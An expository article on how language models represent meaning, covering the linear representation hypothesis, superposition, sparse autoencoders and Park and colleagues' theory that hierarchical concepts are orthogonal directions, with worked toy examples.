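# Semantic structure in language model representations and the limits of describing it with features

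## Representation spaces, features and sparse autoencoders

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Between input and output, the model represents the text only as vectors (lists of numbers), and the arrangement of these vectors reflects relations of meaning. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, usually describe such a vector as a sum of features, which are properties of the input that each have their own direction. This description works well for single properties, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a bridge. It is less clear how well it captures relations between properties, such as that a sparrow is a bird, that no bird is a fish, or that Monday comes before Tuesday.

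To look for relations of this kind in a model, researchers need an outside list of them. Much of the work on hierarchy uses WordNet, a database of English words that a group at Princeton University began building by hand in the 1980s. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into sets and links each set to a more general one by an is-a relation. These links lead from "sparrow" to "bird" to "animal", with some technical categories in between. Here "bird" is the parent concept and "sparrow" the child. WordNet has no comparable link for exclusion, where at most one of the concepts can apply to the same thing. Researchers have to infer exclusion when two categories share a parent. This works for birds and fish but not for musicians and mothers, since a person can be both.

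### From text to scores

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a stored vector for each. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, gives typical vocabularies of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens and typical vector lengths of 768 to 8,192 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to each vector, using the vectors of other tokens in the text as well, and adds it to that vector. The vector for "bank" therefore comes to depend on whether "river" appears nearby. The vector at a given token and layer is called an activation, and the space containing a layer's activations is its representation space.

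At the top of the stack the model turns the last activation into a prediction. It has one unembedding vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the score of a token is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the final activation: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. The softmax formula, which Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, take as their starting point, converts scores into probabilities. For a final activation $h$ and unembedding vectors $u_y$,

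$$p(y) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot u_y)}{\sum_{v} \exp(h \cdot u_v)}.$$

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) uses a toy example in which "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" each have two coordinates of plus or minus one, the first for royalty and the second for gender. Suppose these are the words' unembedding vectors, and the text "The ruler of a kingdom is a" produces the activation (2, −0.5).

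| Word | Unembedding vector | Score | Probability | Probability after adding (0, 1) to the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, −1) | 2.5 | 71.8% | 26.4% |
| queen | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 26.4% | 71.8% |
| man | (−1, −1) | −1.5 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| woman | (−1, 1) | −2.5 | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum in the denominator. The log odds of "king" against "queen" are therefore the dot product of the activation with the difference between the two unembedding vectors. Here the difference is (0, −2) and the dot product is 1. For a given activation, these differences determine the relative probabilities of words, and much of the geometry of meaning concerns them.

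### Reading and steering along a direction

A direction is a vector with its length disregarded. The dot product of an activation with a vector of length one measures how far the activation extends in that vector's direction. A linear readout is a simple test that takes the dot product of an activation with a fixed vector and compares it with a threshold. In the toy case, the vector (1, 0) with threshold zero accepts every point whose first coordinate is positive, which separates the royal words from the common ones. In any number of dimensions, the accepted region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

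Steering uses a direction to change the output. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the team behind the Qwen models, writes the usual form as $h' = h + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the property. In the last column of the table, adding (0, 1) moves the activation to (2, 0.5) and swaps the probabilities of "king" and "queen", while the royal words remain the most likely. A successful readout shows that the activation contains some information, but showing that the output depends on that information requires an intervention such as steering.

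The vector used to read a feature from an activation can differ from the vector that the feature adds to it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose a text about a cat adds (1, 0) to the activation and a happy text adds (1, 1). A text with both features then has the activation (2, 1). The two directions overlap heavily, so reading "cat" by taking the dot product with its own vector, (1, 0), gives 2 instead of the correct value, 1. Using (1, −1) gives 1, because its dot product with (1, 1) is zero and "happy" therefore doesn't affect the result. The readout vector for "happy" is (0, 1). To read each feature without interference, its readout vector must be at right angles to the vectors that the other features add.

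### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is usually taken to mean that concepts are directions in representation space and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength. Researchers also state it in stronger and weaker forms. The idea goes back to *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013), which found that in the word vectors of an early neural language model, "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" is very close to "Queen". The toy coordinates reproduce this: (1, −1) − (−1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1). If the step from male to female is the same vector for commoners and monarchs, that vector gives the direction for gender.

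Jiang and colleagues offer a reason why training would produce this. Suppose that, in every context that leaves gender open, a model gives the same odds for "king" against "queen" as for "man" against "woman". By the softmax formula, the two differences of unembedding vectors then have the same dot product with the activations from all those contexts, so the differences are parallel within the space those activations span. Real text seldom meets this strict condition. Jiang and colleagues therefore also prove, for a simplified part of the training problem, that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step, aligns such differences even without it.

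The analogies are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the items in analogy tests of this form but fewer than 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark. When Guha repeated the king and queen sum on the token embeddings of a modern language model, "queen" was only somewhere among the 40 nearest tokens, even with tokens containing "king" or "woman" removed. Guha counts this in favour of the hypothesis. A place in the top 40 is well above chance in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, but it falls well short of the exact parallelogram in the toy case. Even so, Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and most of the papers they classify base a method on the hypothesis without testing it.

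### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. As *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) recounts, a purely linear network does best by keeping the most important features, one per dimension, and dropping the others. A network with nonlinear steps can instead use superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions in nearly orthogonal directions, and filter out the interference that the overlap causes.

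High-dimensional spaces make this easy, because two random directions in them are almost always close to perpendicular. A standard inequality that Garg and colleagues use bounds the chance that the dot product of two random unit vectors exceeds $\mu$ by $2\exp(-d\mu^2/2)$. For 4,096 dimensions and an overlap of 0.1, this bound is under three in a billion, so one can draw about 28,000 random directions and still have some chance that no two overlap by more than 0.1.

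Placing vectors deliberately fits more directions into a space than placing them at random. Guha used an optimiser to push vectors apart, fitted a formula to the results and applied it to Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions. The model's token embeddings suggested a tolerated overlap of about 0.065, and at that overlap the formula gives roughly 40 million directions, compared with 277 for random placement. The estimate of 40 million is rough, since Guha's experiments went no higher than 32,000 vectors and the formula extrapolates from them by a factor of more than a thousand. A slight change in the tolerated overlap also changes the estimate by orders of magnitude. Guha cautions that the formula estimates how many directions the geometry permits, which may be far more than a model has learned.

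When several features are active at once, their small overlaps add up, which counting directions does not take into account. Let $m$ be the number of features, $k$ the number active on any one input and $d$ the number of dimensions. If features can be read out nonlinearly, classical results show that $d$ need only grow in proportion to $k \log(m/k)$. Garg and colleagues proved that linear readouts need more dimensions. To read every possible combination of $k$ features correctly, $d$ proportional to $k^2 \log m is enough, and $d$ cannot be much smaller. The square appears because the $k$ overlaps may all add error in the same direction, so each has to stay below the permitted error divided by $k$, and the dimensions required grow with the inverse square of the overlap. The number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the growth is slower when more features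 are active together.

That bound covers the worst-case combination of active features. In a typical combination, the overlaps have mixed signs and largely cancel. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that for any given set of active features, $d$ proportional to $k \log m$ then suffices with high probability. With 32,768 features, 50 of them active, a permitted error of half a feature's full strength and a 1% chance of failure, the construction behind the worst-case bound needs about 508,000 dimensions, while Vompa's formula gives about 6,300. Model activations have a few thousand dimensions, so only the second figure is close to what is available. However, Vompa's proof assumes random directions, and learned ones are hardly random. Vompa points out that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December",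 can have similar directions. This overlap helps a readout when the features occur together but causes errors in cases like "Christmas in July".

### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to recover the stock from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained for this purpose. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, define the basic version in two lines:

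$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b.$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a constant offset $b$ from the activation $h$ and takes the dot product of the result with each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$. It then adds a constant to each dot product and replaces negative values with zero. Each row corresponds to one dictionary entry, called a latent, and $z$ lists the latents' activations. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds $h$ by multiplying each latent's direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, by its activation and summing the products. Because activations are never negative, a latent can only add its direction, so the opposite of a property needs a separate latent.

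Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the activations:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The penalty pushes the autoencoder to use few latents for each activation. Take the activation (3, 4) and a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two latents, at strengths 3 and 4, reconstruct the activation exactly with a penalty of $7\lambda$. The third alone, at strength 5, also reconstructs it exactly, but with a penalty of $5\lambda$, so the objective is lower with the single specific latent than with the two general ones.

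ReLU SAEs, named after the function that sets negative values to zero, rely on this penalty to keep most latents off. Top-K SAEs keep the $k$ largest activations, set all others to zero and need no penalty. JumpReLU SAEs have a learned threshold for each latent, below which the latent stays off. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU SAEs for its dictionaries of Qwen3 models. The smallest dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* are Top-K SAEs with about 32,000 latents for activations of 2,048 dimensions, and 50 or 100 latents are active at a time.

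Each of these encoders is a set of linear readouts with a cut-off, so they all have the limits of linear readouts. Vompa infers that language models may hold features packed more densely than an SAE can recover, because a model with many layers could in principle decode them in several steps. It is unknown whether models do this.

### How a latent gets its label

A trained SAE supplies directions but no labels for them. To label a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the latent most strongly and look for what they have in common. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They illustrate the latents they discuss with passages picked from the 20 that activate each most strongly. Nearly all the strongest activations of one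 latent were on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held that latent at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This intervention, called steering, is a useful check because it tests the label on texts that weren't used to choose it.

With thousands or millions of latents, a second language model has to write the labels. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that the strongest examples are often so similar that the labelling model bases its labels too closely on their wording. Its procedure therefore also supplies weaker examples and the output tokens whose scores the latent's direction raises or lowers most. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" still received a high score. A latent labelled "bird" may also stay off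 for some birds, which is harder to detect because the top examples include only text that activated the latent. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring how reliably a latent responds to text that fits its label.

An SAE thus turns an activation into a short list of named latents with their strengths, but some information is lost. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the widely used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries leave out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Dictionaries that are still too small could explain such losses, but in larger ones broad latents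 split into narrow ones, and some fail to activate where a narrower one is active. Interpreting models through SAEs rests on the stronger assumption that a list of the active features and their strengths fully describes an activation, which a larger dictionary would not by itself make true.

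## What it means for semantic structure to be in the space

The claim that a model's vectors contain a relation, such as that a sparrow is a bird, can mean four things. The weakest is that the relation is decodable, meaning that a researcher with the vectors and some labelled examples can fit a readout that recovers it. A stronger claim is that the geometry mirrors the relation, so that related concepts lie close together or at particular angles without any fitting. A third claim, stronger still, is that the geometry mirrors the relation more closely than vectors without meaning would. One test of this is a shuffled control, in which researchers repeat the measurement after randomly reassigning the vectors to words. The strongest claim is that the model uses the relation, so that changing it in the vectors changes the output accordingly.

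### Decoding, mirroring, controls and use

A relation can be decodable even when the distances between vectors don't mirror it. For example, four words for birds and four for fish could have vectors that all have length one and are at right angles to one another. The sum of the four bird vectors works as a readout for "bird", since its dot product with each bird is 1 and with each fish is 0. But all eight words are equally far apart, so the distances don't reflect the two groups, and summing the vectors of a meaningless group of words would give an equally good readout for that group. In general, if no word's vector in a sample is a linear combination of the others, which requires at least as many dimensions as words, some linear readout fits any labels. A readout is therefore informative only if it also works on words not used to fit it.

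Real models show a milder version of this. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, fitted a direction and a threshold for each of a list of animal attributes, such as "can fly" and "lays eggs". On vectors from Gemma-7B, these readouts reached an F1 score of 83%. F1 combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases found. A baseline built on group averages reached 50%, and random directions reached 45%, so the averages recovered little of the attribute information in the vectors. The gap was smaller in two other models, where the baseline reached 62% and 64%.

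A geometric pattern can also match a semantic relation but be no stronger than in a control. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived a link between hierarchy and right angles and reported it for more than 900 WordNet concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that the result is trivially true in high-dimensional spaces and appears even where it should not.

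Apparent hierarchies can also arise in two dimensions. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on overlapping clusters of points, where no cluster was a parent of another. For each cluster, they took the latents that fired on all its training points and marked the region where these latents fire together. The regions of inner clusters covered 92–95% of their outer neighbours, while the regions of outer clusters covered only 70–73% of their inner neighbours. Someone who saw only these overlaps could mistake the inner clusters for parent concepts.

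Beating a control doesn't show that the model uses the structure either. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that SAE features which tend to occur together also lie together in space, far more than random geometry would predict, but this measurement doesn't involve the model's output. At the final layer, a part of the activation at right angles to every difference between unembedding vectors has no effect on the probabilities. A perfect map of the animal kingdom could lie there and pass any shuffled control, and deleting it wouldn't change the probabilities. Such structure could come from the statistics of text. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a hierarchical geometry for word2vec, an early method of learning word vectors, from the tendency of words that are close in WordNet to occur together.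 Word2vec has no later layers that could use the hierarchy.

Lee and colleagues therefore separate the formation of a representation from its use, which only an intervention such as steering can show.

### Angles that the output leaves open

Mirroring is a claim about geometry, and some of the geometry depends on a choice of coordinates. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that a model's behaviour doesn't fix the angles between its vectors. Take any invertible matrix $A$, which is a linear change of coordinates that another matrix can undo. Multiply every unembedding vector $u$ by $A$ and every final activation $h$ by the inverse transpose of $A$. All scores stay the same, because

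$$(A u)\cdot(A^{-\top} h) = u^{\top} A^{\top} A^{-\top} h = u \cdot h.$$

Suppose that the unembedding vectors of "sparrow" and "robin" both have length one and are 60 degrees apart. The matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.577 \\ 0 & 1.155 \end{pmatrix}$$

makes them orthogonal.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of "sparrow" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Vector of "robin" | (0.5, 0.866) | (0, 1) |
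| Angle between them | 60° | 90° |
| Activation | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Score of "sparrow" | 2 | 2 |
| Score of "robin" | 1 | 1 |

The original vectors have a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) of 0.5, which a researcher might attribute to both words naming birds. In the new coordinates the similarity is zero, yet the two versions give the same probabilities for every text. The origin is also arbitrary, because adding one constant vector to all unembedding vectors changes every score for a given activation by the same amount, which cancels in the softmax.

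This freedom has limits. A single matrix can make a set of vectors orthogonal if none is a linear combination of the others, but such a set can have only as many vectors as the space has dimensions, and a vocabulary has many more tokens than that. Additive relations are also the same in every version of the space. If the step from "king" to "queen" equals the step from "man" to "woman" in one version, it does in all of them. A half-space remains a half-space and contains the same activations, as long as its readout vector changes along with them.

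Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that two models with the same number of dimensions and identical probabilities for every text differ only by an invertible matrix and a constant shift of the unembedding vectors. This holds if the activations of one model span its whole space, and the differences between its unembedding vectors do too. Many linear properties are then present either in all models with the same behaviour or in none. If the vectors don't span the space, the parts of them that never affect a score can take any shape, even a nonlinear one.

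In practice, the geometry seems to be more regular than the output requires. Researchers often plot vectors along the few directions in which they vary most. Large distortions in the unused parts of the space would dominate these plots, but the plots regularly show the parallel lines of word analogies. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may make some of the equivalent models more likely than others. If so, angles could be stable across trained models, but showing this would require comparing several training runs. Park and colleagues instead choose coordinates on the principle that concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, should be orthogonal. In practice, they do this by whitening the unembedding vectors.

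### Several linear hypotheses

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, September 2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. The "group" in the title is a set of reversible changes to the vectors that count, under a given claim, as mere changes of description. To state a claim fully, a researcher has to name this group, the kind of mathematical object that stands for the feature, the procedure that computes the object, and the property the object supposedly has.

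These objects behave differently when the coordinates change. In the analogy version of the hypothesis, a feature is the displacement $v$ from one vector to another, and a change of coordinates by a matrix $A$ turns it into $Av$. In the decoding version, a feature is a readout vector $w$, which has to become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same results. A computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, and researchers often compare them by cosine similarity or steer with a readout vector. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert one into the other consistently in all coordinate systems. The conversion requires a fixed definition of angle, and also of scale if the length of the result matters.

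The table follows their audit of common measurements. Each row allows fewer changes than the one above, so anything that survives the changes in one row also survives those in the rows below.

| Changes that count as redescription | What survives them |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Equal steps between word pairs; the existence of a linear readout; the strengths in a sum of features; whether one subspace contains another |
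| Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling | Right angles and cosine similarities between directions; which neighbour is nearest; the directions of greatest variance |
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Distances; the length of a steering vector; the reconstruction error of an SAE |

Claims about hierarchy can therefore sound alike but differ in strength. One claim is that the readout for "bird" accepts only activations that the readout for "animal" also accepts, which remains true under every change in the top row. Another is that the step from "animal" to "bird" is at right angles to the direction for "animal", which some of those changes can make false. SAEs combine two rows. An activation is still a sum of features after any invertible change of coordinates, but training minimises the squared length of the reconstruction error, which depends on the scale of each axis. A researcher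 who stretched the space along one axis could therefore get a different dictionary from the same texts.

The choice of group can also shift within a single study. Arditi and colleagues found a vector connected with a model's refusal of harmful requests. They added it to activations, where the result depends on the vector's length as well as its direction, and they also removed each activation's component along it, where the result depends only on direction. Both interventions worked, and they reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues consider each use legitimate but think the conclusion drawn from the two together is stronger than either supports.

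It also matters where in the model similarity is measured. An attention layer computes how much weight to give each token by taking dot products between query vectors and key vectors. Multiplying all queries by a matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves these products unchanged, and this change can be built into the layer's weights. Two sets of weights can therefore compute the same function but give different cosine similarities between the same two keys. Many models encode word order by rotating queries and keys, which rules out some of these matrices but leaves others that change the cosines.

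Yao and colleagues accept that a trained network's angles are facts about that network, even if other networks could have had the same output. But they hold that anyone who generalises from such angles must first show that they are stable across random seeds and training runs. That seems fair, because conclusions about how language models represent hierarchy are meant to apply to more than one network.

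### Weak and strong feature hypotheses

Claims that features are linear are also ambiguous about how many features are. Lee and colleagues adopt a distinction that Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher, drew in 2024 between a weak hypothesis, that some of the features a network uses are directions, and a strong one, that all of them are. Findings such as the Golden Gate Bridge latent support the weak hypothesis, which no counterexample can refute because it allows for features that aren't directions. A counterexample could refute the strong hypothesis. More also depends on the strong hypothesis, because a plan to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one works only if the list is complete.

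Smith accepts the weak hypothesis but doubts the strong one, especially when it is combined with the assumption that every direction has a single meaning that people can understand. One reason is that concepts have no obvious smallest units. For example, "dog" could be one feature or a collection of breeds. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. A dictionary with room for nine entries may give each coloured shape its own entry, which makes the dictionary longer and hides the fact that colours and shapes combine freely.

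Smith argues more fundamentally that a system can have knowledge without anything inside it that stands for that knowledge. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program can move its knights correctly using a collection of shortcuts, with no internal item for the rule about knights. If it picks a move by searching through thousands of continuations, its choice depends on the whole search, and the reasons for it may not be stored anywhere in the program. A program may also have explicit variables that have no meaning in terms of the input, such as a counter for how often it has repeated a step. Labelling latents by the texts that activate them would miss such variables.

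The best reply is that much of this concerns how a network computes, while the linear hypothesis concerns what its activations carry from one layer to the next. The hypothesis can hold even if the rule for knights is implicit in the weights, as long as the activations represent information such as the knight's position as directions. Some apparent failures of linearity have also turned out to come from badly chosen features. Lee and colleagues describe an example in a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues fitted linear readouts to the model's activations to predict whether a disc was black or white, and these were right only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the readouts instead predicted whether the disc belonged to the player about to move.

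This reply defends a narrower claim than the safety plan needs, because a complete list of what the activations carry would still omit whatever is only in the weights. Even the narrower claim has exceptions. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Yao and colleagues note that a circle lies in a plane, which is as linear as a line, but position on a circle isn't a property that is simply on or off. Lee and colleagues also cite an older type of network that stores a token's position in concentric layers instead of along a direction. The strong hypothesis is therefore false if taken literally, but it is unknown how much of what a large model represents falls under such exceptions.

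### Directions, instances and attributes

Whether a space captures a hierarchy also depends on what a concept is. If a concept is a direction, "bird" is a vector, and a vector by itself doesn't determine which things are birds. Representing the fact that all birds are animals then requires an extra rule, for example that the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus something else, so that adding "bird" to an activation always adds "animal" too. Two mutually exclusive concepts can point in opposite directions, as "male" and "female" do in the work of Park and colleagues. But if "bird" and "fish" point in opposite directions, no direction is opposite to both, so "mammal" can't be represented in the same way.

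Zhang and colleagues define a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies. Researchers do much the same when they label a latent from the passages that activate it. Inclusion means that one set is part of another, and exclusion means that two sets share no members. These definitions are exact but depend on the sample. In a collection of texts that never mentions a musician with children, "musician" and "mother" exclude each other. If all the birds in the sample have feathers and nothing else does, "bird" and "feathered" are the same concept.

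The sets people have in mind can also differ from those a dictionary contains. In 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrowest latent that fired on at least 70% of the words beginning with a given letter. The inputs it fired on roughly matched those words in only 5% of cases. The latent for "b", for instance, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox".

A concept can also be a set of shared attributes. Xiong takes this idea from formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory in which a concept consists of a set of objects and a set of attributes. The objects are all those that have every attribute in the concept, and the attributes are all those that the objects share. Suppose that sparrows and eagles lay eggs and have feathers, that eagles also hunt, and that trout lay eggs and have gills. "Lays eggs and has feathers" then forms a concept with sparrows and eagles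 as its objects. Adding "hunts" gives a narrower concept that contains only eagles. A child concept therefore has more attributes than its parent and fewer objects. Two concepts exclude each other when no object has all the attributes of both.

Xiong represents each attribute as a half-space of the representation space, and each concept as the region where the half-spaces of its attributes overlap. Xiong proves that these regions form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a narrowest common parent and a broadest common child. Any table of objects and attributes yields a lattice, even one made with random directions, so the evidence about language models comes from a comparison with WordNet rather than from the theorem. To test whether one concept includes another, Xiong checked how far the child showed the attributes that were strong in the parent. For animals, this predicted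 the WordNet relations with F1 scores of 72–77%, compared with 63–67% for a baseline that used group averages. For cognition concepts, the scores were 61–70%.

The method handles exclusion less well. In the standard version, Xiong shifts the vectors so that the boundaries of all the half-spaces pass through one point. That point belongs to every region, so any two regions overlap, and two concepts can exclude each other only if no word happens to lie in the overlap. Nothing is both a horse and a zebra, but when Xiong computed the overlap of the two concepts, the top results were "horse", "pony" and "stallion".

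## Categories as polytopes and hierarchies as orthogonal directions

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe, Yibo Jiang and Victor Veitch propose a theory in which the concepts in a category are the corners of a polytope. For example, the vectors for bird, fish and mammal can form a triangle, though they can't all point in opposite directions. Park et al. derive this shape, and a set of right angles between parent and child concepts, from a definition of steering as changing one concept and nothing else. They then look for both in the models Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B.

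### Fixing the angles

Whether two directions are orthogonal depends on the coordinates, and the same model can be written in many coordinate systems. The coordinates used here come from the 2023 paper by Park and colleagues and are based on causally separable concepts. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. For example, language and gender are causally separable because a model can write "king", "queen", "roi" or "reine". The contrast between dog and cat is not causally separable from the contrast between mammal and bird, because no bird is a dog or a cat. A causal inner product measures lengths and angles so that the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal.

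Under a causal inner product, a concept has the same direction for reading and for steering. For example, the vector from the unembedding of "king" to that of "queen" points the same way as the vector that steers the model from male to female words. Yao and colleagues proved that such a match requires a fixed definition of angle, which the causal inner product provides.

Park and colleagues estimate this inner product by whitening. Let $u_y$ be the unembedding vector of token $y$, $\bar u$ the average over the vocabulary, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. The whitened vector is

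$$g_y = \Sigma^{-1/2}(u_y - \bar u).$$

After this step, the vocabulary has a variance of one in every direction. Multiplying all final activations by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ keeps the model's probabilities the same. Every token counts equally in the average and the covariance, however rare it is in text.

### Steering that leaves the children alone

In the 2023 version of the theory, a vector represents a concept if adding it to any activation makes the concept more likely and leaves the probabilities of all causally separable concepts unchanged. This definition is too weak for hierarchies because a vector that mixes two concepts can satisfy it. For example, a vector for "animal" could also make mammals more likely relative to birds and still meet the definition, because the contrast between mammal and bird only makes sense for animals and so isn't causally separable from "animal".

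Park et al. therefore change the definition so that the vector for a concept must also leave every subordinate concept unchanged. They treat an attribute such as "mammal" as the set of tokens that have it, and call it subordinate to "animal" if every mammal token is also an animal token. A contrast such as mammal against bird is subordinate to "animal" if both mammal and bird are.

The paper's Theorem 4 follows from this condition. Adding a vector $v$ to an activation changes the log odds of token $y_1$ against token $y_0$ by $v \cdot (g_{y_1} - g_{y_0})$. If both tokens are animals, the contrast between them is subordinate to "animal", so this change must be zero and the two tokens must have the same dot product with $v$. The same is true of two tokens that are not animals. If only $y_1$ is an animal, its odds against $y_0$ must rise, so animals have a higher dot product with $v$ than other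 tokens do. Moving the origin of the space sets the lower dot product to zero. One origin works for several concepts at once if there are as many linearly independent concept directions as dimensions.

So far each concept only has a direction. For a direction of length one, let $b$ be the dot product that all members share. Park et al. give the concept's vector the length $b$, so that

$$v_w \cdot g_y = \begin{cases} \lVert v_w \rVert^2 & \text{if } y \text{ has attribute } w,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

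Because the vectors have lengths, they can be added and subtracted. For example, the vector for bird minus the vector for mammal raises the scores of birds, lowers those of mammals and leaves those of all other words unchanged. The theorem also implies that "cat" and "dog" have exactly the same value along the animal vector. Park et al. expect this to hold only approximately after training, with members' values clustered around one number, non-members' values clustered around zero, and the two groups far enough apart to distinguish.

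### Sparrow, trout and rock

We can check the theorem by hand in two dimensions. Let $a$ and $w$ be two orthogonal vectors of length one, and let the whitened vectors of three words be sparrow $= a + w$, trout $= a - w$ and rock $= 0$. Their coordinates along $a$ and $w$ are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0).

The vector for "animal" must have the same dot product with "sparrow" and "trout", so its second coordinate is zero. The vector for "bird" must have a dot product of zero with "trout", so its two coordinates are equal. The rule for lengths then gives animal $= a$, bird $= a + w$ and fish $= a - w$.

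| Concept vector | Squared length | Dot product with sparrow | With trout | With rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bird (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| fish (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Each member's dot product with the concept's vector equals that vector's squared length, and each non-member's is zero, as Theorem 4 requires. Adding the "animal" vector to an activation raises the scores of "sparrow" and "trout" by one each, so their relative odds stay the same. Adding the "bird" vector raises only the score of "sparrow".

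### Four right angles

The four relations in Theorem 8 involve up to three levels of a hierarchy, so the example needs one more word. Let $p$ be a unit vector orthogonal to $a$ and $w$, and let oak $= \sqrt{2}\,p$. The vector for "plant" is then also $\sqrt{2}\,p$. "Organism", which covers the sparrow, the trout and the oak, has the vector $\tfrac{2}{3}a + \tfrac{\sqrt{2}}{3}p$. Its dot product with each of the three is 2/3, which is also its squared length.

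| | Relation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A parent is orthogonal to the difference between its child and itself | $a \cdot \big((a+w) - a\big) = a \cdot w = 0$ |
| (b) | A parent is orthogonal to the difference between two of its children | $a \cdot \big((a+w) - (a-w)\big) = a \cdot 2w = 0$ |
| (c) | The difference between two parents is orthogonal to the difference between two children of one of them | $(a - \sqrt{2}\,p) \cdot 2w = 0$ |
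| (d) | The step from grandparent to parent is orthogonal to the step from parent to child | $\big(\tfrac{1}{3}a - \tfrac{\sqrt{2}}{3}p\big) \cdot w = 0$ |

Relation (a) holds because adding the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal" makes birds more likely and other animals less likely, without affecting non-animals. The contrast between birds and other animals is subordinate to "animal", so adding the vector for "animal" must not affect it. Under a causal inner product, this means that the difference and the vector for "animal" are orthogonal. Relation (b) follows from applying (a) to each child and subtracting. For (c), the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between "bird" and "fish" by (b). The vector for "plant" is also orthogonal to that difference, because neither birds nor fish are plants and adding "plant" must not change the odds between two non-plants.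 The difference between "animal" and "plant" is therefore orthogonal to the difference between "bird" and "fish".

Statement (d) follows from (a) and the Pythagorean theorem. By (a), the squared length of each step down the hierarchy is the squared length of the lower concept's vector minus that of the higher concept's vector. The squared lengths of the steps from "organism" to "animal" and from "animal" to "bird" therefore add up to the squared length of the direct step from "organism" to "bird", so the two shorter steps must meet at a right angle.

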